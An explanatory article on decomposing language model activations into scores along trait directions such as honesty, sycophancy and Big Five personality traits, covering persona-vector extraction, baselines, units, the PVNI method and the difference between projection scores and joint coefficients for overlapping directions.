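# Decomposing model activations into scores along trait directions, and what the scores mean

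## What trait directions and trait scores are

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms these lists layer by layer, and uses the last ones to compute a probability for every possible next word. Some of these lists differ consistently depending on whether the model is telling the truth or lying, or whether it is contradicting a user or flattering one. Researchers use such differences to extract *trait directions*, each meant to represent one trait, and then score other lists by how far they extend along each direction. They use the scores to monitor models, and they also add the directions to these lists while a model runs to change how it behaves.

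### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

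h(after layer ℓ) = h(after layer ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

The running total, called the *residual stream*, equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An *activation* is the vector that the residual stream holds at one layer and one token position. A prompt of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 activations, one after each layer at each position. A trait score is hard to interpret without knowing which activation, or which average of activations, it describes.

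These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose activations have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. There is no reason to expect any one of these numbers to stand for a trait such as honesty. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate all the weight matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The number in every slot would change, but lengths and angles would not, so researchers look for traits in directions rather than in individual slots.

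### Scores and steering

In a made-up example, an activation has only three numbers, h = (3, 4, 2), and the trait direction for helpfulness is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1. The *dot product* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. This is the activation's *projection score* for helpfulness. It is the length of the shadow that h casts on the line through u, with a minus sign if the shadow points away from u. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) splits the activation into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it, which here gives (3, 4, 2) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2). Whether 5 is a high score depends on the same model's scores on other text.

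The *cosine* is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on length. The example activation has length 5.39, so its cosine with u is 5 / 5.39, or about 0.93. If every number in the activation doubled, the projection score would rise to 10 and the cosine would stay at 0.93. For two trait directions, both of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, and this value is called the *overlap* of the two directions. Suppose honesty has the direction v = (1, 0, 0). Its overlap with helpfulness is 0.6, and the activation's projection score for honesty is 3. An overlap of zero would mean that the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles). A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more things than that, some of their directions must overlap.

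*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation and letting the model continue its computation from the result. Adding 2u to the example gives (4.2, 5.6, 2), which raises the helpfulness score by 2, to 7. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding α times a vector raises the score along that vector by α times its squared length, which is α for a unit vector. The honesty score also rises by 2 × 0.6, from 3 to 4.2, because the two directions overlap. One can also steer by subtracting the direction, or by removing an activation's whole component along it, which would bring the helpfulness score to zero.

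This arithmetic does not guarantee a change in behaviour, because the later layers process the altered vector nonlinearly. Braun, summarising earlier experiments, reports that steering works on average for many behaviours but often has a negligible effect on individual prompts, or even the opposite of the intended effect.

### The decomposition equation

With several trait directions u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, the basic picture is

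h = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₖuₖ + r,

where the c's are scalars (ordinary numbers), one for each trait, and r is the remainder. It is tempting to read this as a recipe: so much honesty, so much sycophancy, and some other ingredients. But the equation holds for any directions at all. Choose the directions, choose the scalars, define r as whatever is left of h, and the two sides agree. Seven directions drawn at random in a space of 3,584 dimensions would serve as well. With the best-fitting scalars they would account, on average, for 7/3,584 of an activation's squared length, about 0.2%, and the remainder would supply the rest. Nor does a vanishing remainder prove anything by itself, since any 3,584 directions that are linearly independent (none of them a combination of the others) reproduce every activation in that space perfectly. Writing the equation down shows nothing about how the model works.

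The equation does not even fix the scalars. In the example, both of these are true:

(3, 4, 2) = 3v + 5u + (−3, 0, 2)

(3, 4, 2) = 0v + 5u + (0, 0, 2)

The first line uses the two projection scores. The second uses the *joint coefficients*, the weights that bring the weighted sum of the two directions as close as possible to the activation. The activation's honesty component is 3 in the first line and 0 in the second.

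### The linear representation hypothesis

A claim about the network itself could give such an equation content. The *linear representation hypothesis* says that neural networks encode many concepts as directions in activation space. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a version in which a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature. This has the same form as the decomposition equation, but the vectors come from a different source. The hypothesis is about features that the network formed in training, however many there are, whereas a trait decomposition uses seven or ten traits that a researcher picked from a human vocabulary. Everything else that the network encodes about the text ends up in the remainder or leaks into the scores.

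Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual wording of the linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that combining two features adds their vectors and a stronger presence of a feature gives a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim deeper, and a feature can satisfy it while filling a plane or a curved surface. The first claim also matters for trait scores. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a single score along a line cannot specify a point's position on a circle.

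In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues describe clear counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions), including the weekday circle. The weak form (some features are linear directions) has a great deal of support, but they object that nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a feature found not to be a linear direction was not one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and data.

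Whether researchers find linear structure can depend on how they define a feature, how often it occurs in training text, and which layer they examine. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but identified whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations that occur often in training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. The mathematical arguments that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

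The survey cites Agarwal, Navani and Barez, who reported linear directions for sycophancy, truthfulness, refusal, persuasion, pessimism and hallucination. In a 28-layer model, reading and steering worked best at the 15th layer. This is decent evidence for those traits in those models, but it may not hold for extraversion at layer 20 of a different model.

Lee and colleagues also separate two things that a linear representation might mean. One is that a feature is linearly *decodable*, so it can be read off with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The other is that the model *uses* the feature, so changing the activation along the feature's direction changes the output in the corresponding way. A feature can be decodable without the model using it.

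Some uses of a trait score require a stronger form of the hypothesis than others. Braun lists properties of increasing strength. Detecting a trait in a single setting requires only that the score correlate with the trait in that setting. Comparing scores across kinds of text requires that the same direction work in all of them, and treating a score of 6 as more of the trait than a score of 3 requires that the trait's strength increase steadily along the direction. Changing one trait without changing the others also requires that the directions be orthogonal. Braun regards these properties as idealisations that real models meet only in part, and thinks the strong form of the hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformer language models.

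### From concept vectors to persona vectors

The method began with image classifiers, when Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced *concept activation vectors* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations, and the concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They measured how much a small step along the stripes vector would raise the network's output for "zebra". Two of their observations also apply to trait directions. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, were often far from orthogonal. A randomly chosen set of images also produced a vector, so obtaining one did not show that it meant anything. They guarded against this by repeating the training,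 typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeping only concepts whose results stayed consistent.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to language models and to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They read a trait by taking the dot product of an activation and a "reading vector", and controlled it by adding or subtracting the vector. In one experiment, they used TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, and chose answers by their score along a truthfulness direction instead of by the model's probability for each answer. Average accuracy across three Llama 2 chat models rose from 32.3% to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The score therefore contained information that the models' choices did not show. Zou and colleagues cautioned that reading provides evidence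 only of correlation, and that a causal claim requires manipulating the activations.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which automated the extraction of trait directions. The method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activation with the trait and the average without it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Nghiem and colleagues apply the same approach to seven traits at once. They extract unit directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence, then track the projection scores while a model undergoes further training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) classes both methods as ways to detect drift inside a model rather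 than in its responses.

### What a user of the scores has to settle

Having a set of trait directions and an activation doesn't settle how to compute the trait scores, what the scores are evidence of, or whether the traits can vary separately.

When trait directions overlap, a trait score depends on the formula used to compute it. The example activation scored 3 for honesty by one formula and 0 by the other. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different properties of the same vector.

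A high score directly shows that an activation resembles the ones used to compute the direction, in whatever way those stood out. What made them stand out may not be the trait. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector presumably reflected the suits and ties in the pictures of executives, which no one could have known from the scores alone.

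People who steer with several traits at once hope that the traits will vary separately. *PERSONA* (2026), for example, claims that persona vectors support "algebraic composition", so that a user could strengthen one trait and suppress another by vector arithmetic. The overlap between two directions determines how steering along one shifts the score along the other at that layer, but not whether a model that becomes more helpful in its answers also becomes more honest. Two traits with orthogonal directions may still rise and fall together in behaviour, and only an experiment on the model's output can show whether they do.

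## Extracting the directions and setting the zero and unit of each score

Most recent work extracts trait directions with Chen and colleagues' persona-vector pipeline. *PERSONA* uses it for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In this pipeline, a strong language model turns a description of the trait into prompts and questions for the model under study. The researcher still has to make many choices, some of which change the scores considerably.

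### Writing the prompts

The trait's description matters more than its name for interpreting a score. *PERSONA* extracts ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five dimension, and defines its "careless" end as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, qualities many people would be happy to have. An activation with a high "careless" score resembles activations from text with those qualities, which need not contain any mistakes.

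The strong model uses the description to write five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. Half of the questions are for extracting the direction and the other half are for checking it. A separate model, the *judge*, uses the rubric to rate how strongly a response shows the trait, from 0 to 100.

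Papers differ in what they contrast the trait with. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models that write and grade short answers, uses a negative prompt that elicits the trait's opposite. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, compares responses that express the trait with responses that do not. A direction from bluntness to sycophancy would probably also reflect rudeness, unlike one from ordinary politeness to sycophancy.

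The quality of the model that writes the prompts seems to matter less. When *PERSONA* replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a Qwen2.5 model of about a billion parameters, the resulting vectors' score on a personality-steering benchmark fell only from 9.60 to 8.93, still above the 8.39 for a one-adjective prompt. But vectors that steer equally well can point in different directions. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven prompt formats and found that no format steered clearly better than the rest, although the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two research groups could therefore each have an honesty direction that steers well, yet give the same activation quite different honesty scores.

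### Collecting and filtering the responses

A model asked to show a trait may not do so. A model trained to be harmless may refuse to play a cruel character, and its refusals would then enter the average for cruelty. Many pipelines therefore use the judge to remove unsuitable responses. *Persona Matters* keeps a response only if it scores at least 50 for the trait it should show and at least 50 for coherence, a rule taken from Chen and colleagues. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts an altruism direction among others, keeps a pair of responses if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one less than 50. That rule would admit a pair with nearly equal scores, such as 51 and 49. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) requires a larger gap. For each of 240 traits, it generated 2,400 responses with the trait encouraged and 2,400 with it discouraged, and kept the trait only if at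 least ten prompt pairs gave scores 50 or more points apart.

Filtering makes the contrast cleaner, but it also builds the judge's idea of the trait into the direction. If a judge treats exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion, the extraverted responses that pass the filter will contain more of them, and the direction will partly represent exclamation marks. *PERSONA* had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate the same steered responses, and their average ratings differed by at most 3.4 points for any trait and steering strength. The quirks of a single judge are therefore unlikely to explain the ratings, though all three judges could share a misconception.

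The next step is to subtract one average activation from the other, which gives the *difference of means*. In the three-number example used earlier, if the average activation is (7, 5, 3) for the helpful responses and (4, 1, 3) for the unhelpful ones, the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the helpfulness direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, but not other differences that accompany the trait. If the helpful answers are also longer, the direction partly represents length.

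### Token position and layer

Most of these papers average activations over all the tokens of the response. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) instead runs the model on the prompts alone and takes the activation at the final token. That activation can reflect the instruction and the reply the model is about to give. An average over the response also reflects the text the model has already written.

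The evidence conflicts on which position is better. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) reports that response averages gave stronger trait signals than prompt tokens. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) compares directions from three positions, using each to steer Llama 3.3 70B while it chose which of ten statements about extraversion suited it. The direction from the prompt average worked most reliably, the one from the response average less reliably, and the one from the last prompt token failed. Ten statements about one trait are weak evidence, and the best direction for changing a trait may not be the best for measuring it.

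It seems wise to score activations at the same kind of position that supplied the direction. Some of the low cosines in Braun's comparison were between formats that recorded the activation just before the model's answer and formats that recorded it just after. Braun's explanation is that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations.

*PERSONA* chose a layer by steering Qwen2.5-7B with all ten directions at five of its 28 layers and having the judge rate the results. The average rating was 50.5 at layer 5, 53.0 at layer 10, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. Almost half of layer 20's lead over layer 15 comes from carelessness alone, whose rating jumped from 15.6 to 84.4. Dependability and calmness scored above 93 at every layer, as they did without steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* also chose layer 20 of this model. Frising and Balcells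 found that trait directions in Llama 3.3 70B separated contrasting adjectives best in the middle to late layers, so a layer somewhat past the middle is a reasonable place to start.

*Persona Matters* uses one layer for all traits. Decomposing an activation into several traits requires this, because all the directions must apply to the same activation. One decomposition cannot use both an honesty direction from layer 14 and a sycophancy direction from layer 20, even if each is the best available for its trait.

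### Regression and singular-value directions

The difference of means does not depend on how widely activations scatter around their averages. *Linear discriminant analysis*, one of the alternatives Braun tests, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two sets of responses. This gives less weight to activation values that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the trait. With enough data, an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts whether a response is positive or negative yields the same direction.

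The overlap between two traits depends on the extraction method as well as the model, and changing the method can change the overlap a lot. If the difference of means is (1, 0, 1) for honesty and (0, 1, 1) for sycophancy, their overlap is 0.5, which comes entirely from the third number. If the three numbers also vary independently within each set of responses, with variances of 1, 1 and 4, discriminant analysis divides each entry by its variance and gives (1, 0, 0.25) and (0, 1, 0.25), whose overlap is only 0.06. Discriminant analysis can also create overlap. Differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if the two numbers have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 within each set, the corrected directions are proportional to (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), with an overlap of −0.8.

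Frising and Balcells used regression to work with degrees of a trait instead of its presence or absence. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Lady Mary Crawley, and to explain each answer. The answers gave every character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a character description. They then had the model answer ten general questions in line with each description, recorded its activations, and fitted, for each trait and layer,

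trait score = w · activation + constant + error,

where the weight vector w is the trait direction. Before fitting, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. A total from ten five-point items can take only 41 values, so each regression had few points to fit compared with the thousands of numbers in an activation, and many different directions would have fitted them perfectly. Their test on new material is more informative. The directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait.

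Frising and Balcells compared these regression directions with those from *singular-value decomposition*, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and ignores the trait scores. At layer 18, the regression directions for different traits overlapped little. The singular-value directions for different traits tended to line up with one another and were almost orthogonal to the regression directions at the last prompt token. The choice of method therefore affects whether the model appears to have five nearly separate traits or something close to a single shared axis. Frising and Balcells conclude that the direction of greatest variance holds no information about the traits, which is plausible because the largest source of variation need not be personality.

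Methods with more freedom also overfit more easily. Braun found that discriminant analysis completely separated positive and negative activations for behaviours where the two overlapped along the difference of means, but the analysis used the same 1,000 activations to find the direction and to display the separation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels. The difference of means requires estimating only two averages, so it is the safer default when data are scarce.

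### Predicting whether a direction works

Braun also looked for ways to predict, before steering, whether a difference of means would work. The test used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between behaviours. Two properties of the extraction data predicted which behaviours would respond well to steering.

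One was *directional agreement*, the average cosine between the difference for each pair of responses and the average difference. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. The differences (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, but their average is (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.45 and a cosine of 0.45 with each. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

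The other was *separability*, the distance between the positive and negative averages along the direction divided by the typical standard deviation within each set. If the averages lie 2 units apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separability of 4, and hardly any activations fall on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 2, separability drops to 1 and the two sets overlap heavily. Separability is the more useful property for scoring because it shows directly how often a single score would mislead.

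Sample size is less of a problem. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and using 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, since the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs.

A stable direction isn't necessarily a good one. Prompts that included an explicit instruction gave far more consistent differences, and ten pairs were often enough for a cosine above 0.95, but the resulting vectors steered no better. An instruction that recurs in every pair probably shifts all the differences the same way, whether or not that shift corresponds to the behaviour. Persona-vector pipelines reuse a handful of system prompts across many questions, so high agreement in their data may come partly from the wording of those prompts.

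### Setting the zero

Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets of responses have in common, but a new activation still contains that shared part, which contributes to its score. Suppose a model's average activation over ordinary text has length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 with the honesty direction. It then adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to every honesty score, so two texts with raw scores of 7 and 4 are 2 above and 1 below the average. If the same average activation has a cosine of −0.02 with the sycophancy direction, ordinary text will score 5 for honesty and −2 for sycophancy on average. This difference only reflects where the model's activations are centered, so it isn't evidence about the model's character.

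Subtracting a baseline activation before taking the dot product fixes this. Subtracting the baseline's score from the raw score gives the same result. The choice of baseline determines what zero means. In the helpfulness example, the activation (3, 4, 2) had a raw score of 5. The unhelpful average (4, 1, 3) scores 3.2 and the helpful average (7, 5, 3) scores 8.2, so their midpoint is 5.7. The activation therefore scores 1.8 with the unhelpful average as the baseline and −0.7 with the midpoint. With ordinary text as the baseline, zero would mean "typical for this model", and the activation's score could be positive or negative. The choice of baseline matters much less for changes over time, because subtracting an earlier score from a later one cancels any fixed baseline, provided that the direction and the test questions stay the same.

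### Setting the unit

Raw scores have no common unit across models. A model with longer activations tends to produce larger scores, and so may a later layer of the same model. If the positive and negative averages for honesty lie 6 apart in one model and 60 apart in another, a rise of 3 covers half the distance in the first and a twentieth in the second. This distance also differs between traits within one model. Steering strengths lack a common unit too. Frising and Balcells found that Llama 3.3 70B produced gibberish at strengths beyond 0.4, while *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tests strengths up to 2.5. The two studies multiply different vectors by these strengths and add the results at different places.

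Braun uses a scale that fixes both the zero and the unit. The midpoint between the two averages is 0, the positive average is +1 and the negative average is −1. For an activation a, a midpoint m and an unnormalised difference of means s, the score is

2 × (a − m) · s / (s · s).

The helpfulness example scores −0.28, slightly on the unhelpful side. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the scores on ordinary text would make +1 mean one standard deviation above the usual level.

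Neither scale makes scores fully comparable across traits. On Braun's scale, +1 is the position of the average response to the positive prompts. If the honesty prompts asked for mild candour and the sycophancy prompts for shameless flattery, +1 would mean modest honesty but extreme sycophancy. Using standard deviations avoids this dependence on the prompts, but the scores then depend on which text counts as ordinary, and small changes in a trait that hardly varies in that text will produce large scores.

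### Persona-Vector Neutral Interpolation

Ma and colleagues try to give trait scores a meaningful unit by tying them to a judge's ratings. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutral Interpolation (PVNI), estimates how strongly a model shows a trait when nobody has asked it to show or suppress that trait.

The model answers a set of questions under a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt. The judge rates the positive and negative answers from 0 to 100, and the average ratings become the two *anchors*. The researchers also compute the average activation in each of the three conditions. They call the step from the negative to the positive average v_p and the step from the negative to the neutral average v_n. The weight

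w = (v_n · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)

is 0 if the neutral average projects onto the negative end of the axis and 1 if it projects onto the positive end. The method then clips the weight to the range from 0 to 1 and computes

score = negative anchor + w × (positive anchor − negative anchor).

With anchors of 10 and 90 and a weight of 0.35, the score is 10 + 0.35 × 80 = 38.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two self-report questionnaires and with a judge's ratings of free-form answers. They used ten sets of reworded prompts for each method and measured how much the scores varied. The means and standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

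| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

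PVNI had the smallest spread for every trait, and the same held for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its spread was much smaller than that of judged answers for extraversion, but only negligibly smaller for agreeableness. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the questionnaires used paraphrases of the same items while the other two methods used different questions about the same trait.

Low spread also doesn't make a method accurate, since one that always returned 50 would have no spread. The four methods' scores for Qwen's extraversion range from 42.9 to 66.7, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. PVNI's extraversion score was 16 points lower than the judge's rating of free-form answers for Qwen but 12 points higher for Llama (51.0 against 39.3), so no constant correction would reconcile the two methods. Ma and colleagues claim reduced variance but not absolute calibration.

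The judge's ratings of the positive and negative answers set the scale of the score, and the activations determine only the weight. If the judge rated the same answers 80 and 20 instead of 90 and 10, a score of 38 would become 41. The formula also assumes that ratings rise evenly along the axis. If the judge would give 70 to behaviour halfway between the anchors, where the formula gives 50, intermediate scores will be off even though both ends are right.

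Clipping can hide signs that the method is not working properly. A weight of 1.2 means that the neutral average projects beyond the positive one, so the prompt meant to elicit the trait moved the activations less far along the axis than having no such prompt. Without clipping, the score would be 106, an obvious warning. With clipping, it is 90, the same as for a weight of 1.0 or 1.6. Clipping can also make the method look more stable than it is, because weights that vary between 1.0 and 1.3 across sets of prompts all become 1. Clipping matters most for traits near the top or bottom of the scale.

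A neutral average may also lie far from the axis, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. If v_p is (10, 0), then a v_n of (3.5, 0) and a v_n of (3.5, 8) both give a weight of 0.35. In the first case, the neutral behaviour is about a third of the way between the two extremes. In the second, it differs from both extremes mainly in some other respect. A score of 38 does not show this unless the researcher also reports the distance from the axis.

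## Computing the components when the directions overlap

Projection scores and joint coefficients agree only when the trait directions are orthogonal, and extracted directions usually aren't. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) traces the overlap to concepts that occur together in the data. In a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so an image classifier's vectors for them point in similar directions. Nghiem and colleagues extract seven trait directions, which also overlap. In all four models, the overlaps are positive among the traits favourable to alignment and among the unfavourable ones, and between −0.20 and −0.45 across the two groups.

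The honesty and helpfulness directions from the earlier example, v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), have an overlap of 0.6. Suppose an activation, after subtracting the baseline, is twice the honesty direction, so h = 2v₁ = (2, 0, 0). Its helpfulness score is 1.2, 0 or about 0.63, depending on the formula.

### Projection scores and joint coefficients

Put the trait directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The projection scores are then

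s = Vᵀh,

where Vᵀ is V with its columns turned into rows. This is shorthand for taking the dot product of h with each direction in turn. The example gives s = (2, 1.2). The helpfulness score of 1.2 comes entirely from the overlap, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

The joint coefficients c make the remainder, h − Vc, as short as possible, which happens when it is orthogonal to every trait direction. If it still extended along one of them, changing that direction's weight would shorten it further. Therefore

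Vᵀ(h − Vc) = 0, which gives s = Gc and c = G⁻¹s.

Here G = VᵀV is the *Gram matrix*, the table of dot products between all pairs of directions. For unit directions it has ones on the diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. With two traits and an overlap g, the equation s = Gc reads

s₁ = c₁ + g c₂
s₂ = g c₁ + c₂.

Each projection score is the trait's own coefficient plus g times the other trait's coefficient, where g is the overlap between the two directions. Solving for the coefficients gives c₁ = (s₁ − g s₂) / (1 − g²) and c₂ = (s₂ − g s₁) / (1 − g²). In the example, c₁ = (2 − 0.6 × 1.2) / 0.64 = 2 and c₂ = (1.2 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.64 = 0.

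A projection score measures how far the activation extends along a direction, for whatever reason, while a joint coefficient is the amount of that direction in the best-fitting combination of all the listed traits. The helpfulness score of 1.2 correctly places the activation on the helpful side of the baseline, but the honesty direction alone accounts for that.

Conversely, the activation v₂ − 0.6v₁ = (0, 0.8, 0) has a projection score of 0 for honesty but a joint coefficient of −0.6. Its helpfulness component, v₂, extends 0.6 along honesty, so the fit subtracts 0.6v₁ to bring the total to 0. Both patterns also occur in regression when predictors are correlated. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* attributes a low regression weight combined with a high structure coefficient (the predictor's correlation with the fitted values) to correlated predictors, and calls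 the opposite combination suppression. A researcher who looks only at the weights may dismiss a predictor that is closely related to the outcome.

The length of a direction also affects the two kinds of score differently. If a researcher forgets to divide a difference of means by its length, and that length is 2, its projection score will be twice what it should be and its joint coefficient will be half.

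### Projecting the other traits out of a direction

Some researchers alter the direction instead of solving for all the coefficients together. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, study appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as how pleasant it is or who is responsible for it. They fit a separate regression for each appraisal and use its weights as that appraisal's vector. To isolate one appraisal from the rest, they compute its *unique effect* vector

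z = (I − P)v, with P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ,

where W contains the vectors of all the other appraisals and I is the identity matrix. P turns any vector into the nearest combination of those other vectors, so z is the part of v that they cannot reproduce.

For honesty in the two-trait example, the nearest multiple of v₂ is 0.6v₂. This gives z₁ = v₁ − 0.6v₂ = (0.64, −0.48, 0), which has length 0.8. To see how z₁ relates to the joint coefficient, write the activation as h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + remainder and take the dot product of both sides with z₁. The helpfulness term vanishes because z₁ is orthogonal to v₂. The remainder vanishes because it is orthogonal to every combination of the trait directions. This leaves

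z₁ · h = c₁(z₁ · v₁) = c₁ × (length of z₁)².

In numbers, 1.28 = c₁ × 0.64, so c₁ = 2. The score along a unique-effect vector is therefore the joint coefficient on a different scale.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, apply this construction to jealousy of another person's success. They take two factors from psychology, the other person's superiority and how relevant the domain is to one's self-image, and add the day of the week as a placebo that shouldn't affect jealousy. They extract each direction as a difference of means, project out the other two directions, and rescale the result to length 1. In the running example, the rescaled vectors give scores of 1.6 for honesty and 0 for helpfulness. The 1.6 is the joint coefficient multiplied by 0.8, the length of z₁ before rescaling. Shou and Guan then standardise all scores to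 mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This cancels the multiplication by length, so their scores equal standardised joint coefficients.

They use these scores to predict each activation's score along a separate jealousy direction. In the middle to late layers of eight models, superiority and relevance both had strong positive weights, while the weight of the weekday, a placebo, stayed near zero, which is reassuring. The high accuracy of the linear fit is weaker evidence for their suggestion that models represent jealousy as a weighted combination of the factors. A score along any direction is by definition a linear function of the activation, so if the activations differ mainly because the scenes differ in superiority and relevance, a linear fit is likely to do well however the model computes jealousy.

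The "purified" vectors are not orthogonal to each other, either. In the example they are (0.8, −0.6, 0) for honesty and (0, 1, 0) for helpfulness, with an overlap of −0.6. Each is orthogonal to the other trait's original direction. Adding (0.8, −0.6, 0) to an activation raises the honesty projection score by 0.8 and leaves the helpfulness projection score unchanged, but it lowers the helpfulness joint coefficient by 0.75. Adding the original v₁ leaves the helpfulness coefficient unchanged but raises the helpfulness projection score by 0.6. The claim that an intervention "changed only honesty" can therefore be true for one kind of score and false for the other, even before later layers process the activation.

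The best vector for reading a trait therefore differs from the vector that represents it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns the two as a pair in vision networks. For a clean reading, the reading vector must be orthogonal to the vectors that represent all the other concepts. In the example, the vector (1, −0.75, 0) does this for honesty, since its dot product is 1 with v₁ and 0 with v₂. The reading vector should also be orthogonal to *distractors*, meaning anything else that varies in the activations. A joint fit can't ensure that, because it removes only the traits on the researcher's list.

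### Why squared scores are not shares

If the directions are orthogonal, the squared scores add up to the squared length of the part of the activation that the directions reproduce (Pythagoras' theorem), so one can use them to say that an activation is, for example, 70% honesty and 30% helpfulness. This doesn't work with overlapping directions. The example activation has squared length 4, but its squared projection scores add up to 4 + 1.44 = 5.44, so honesty would account for 100% of the activation and helpfulness for another 36%.

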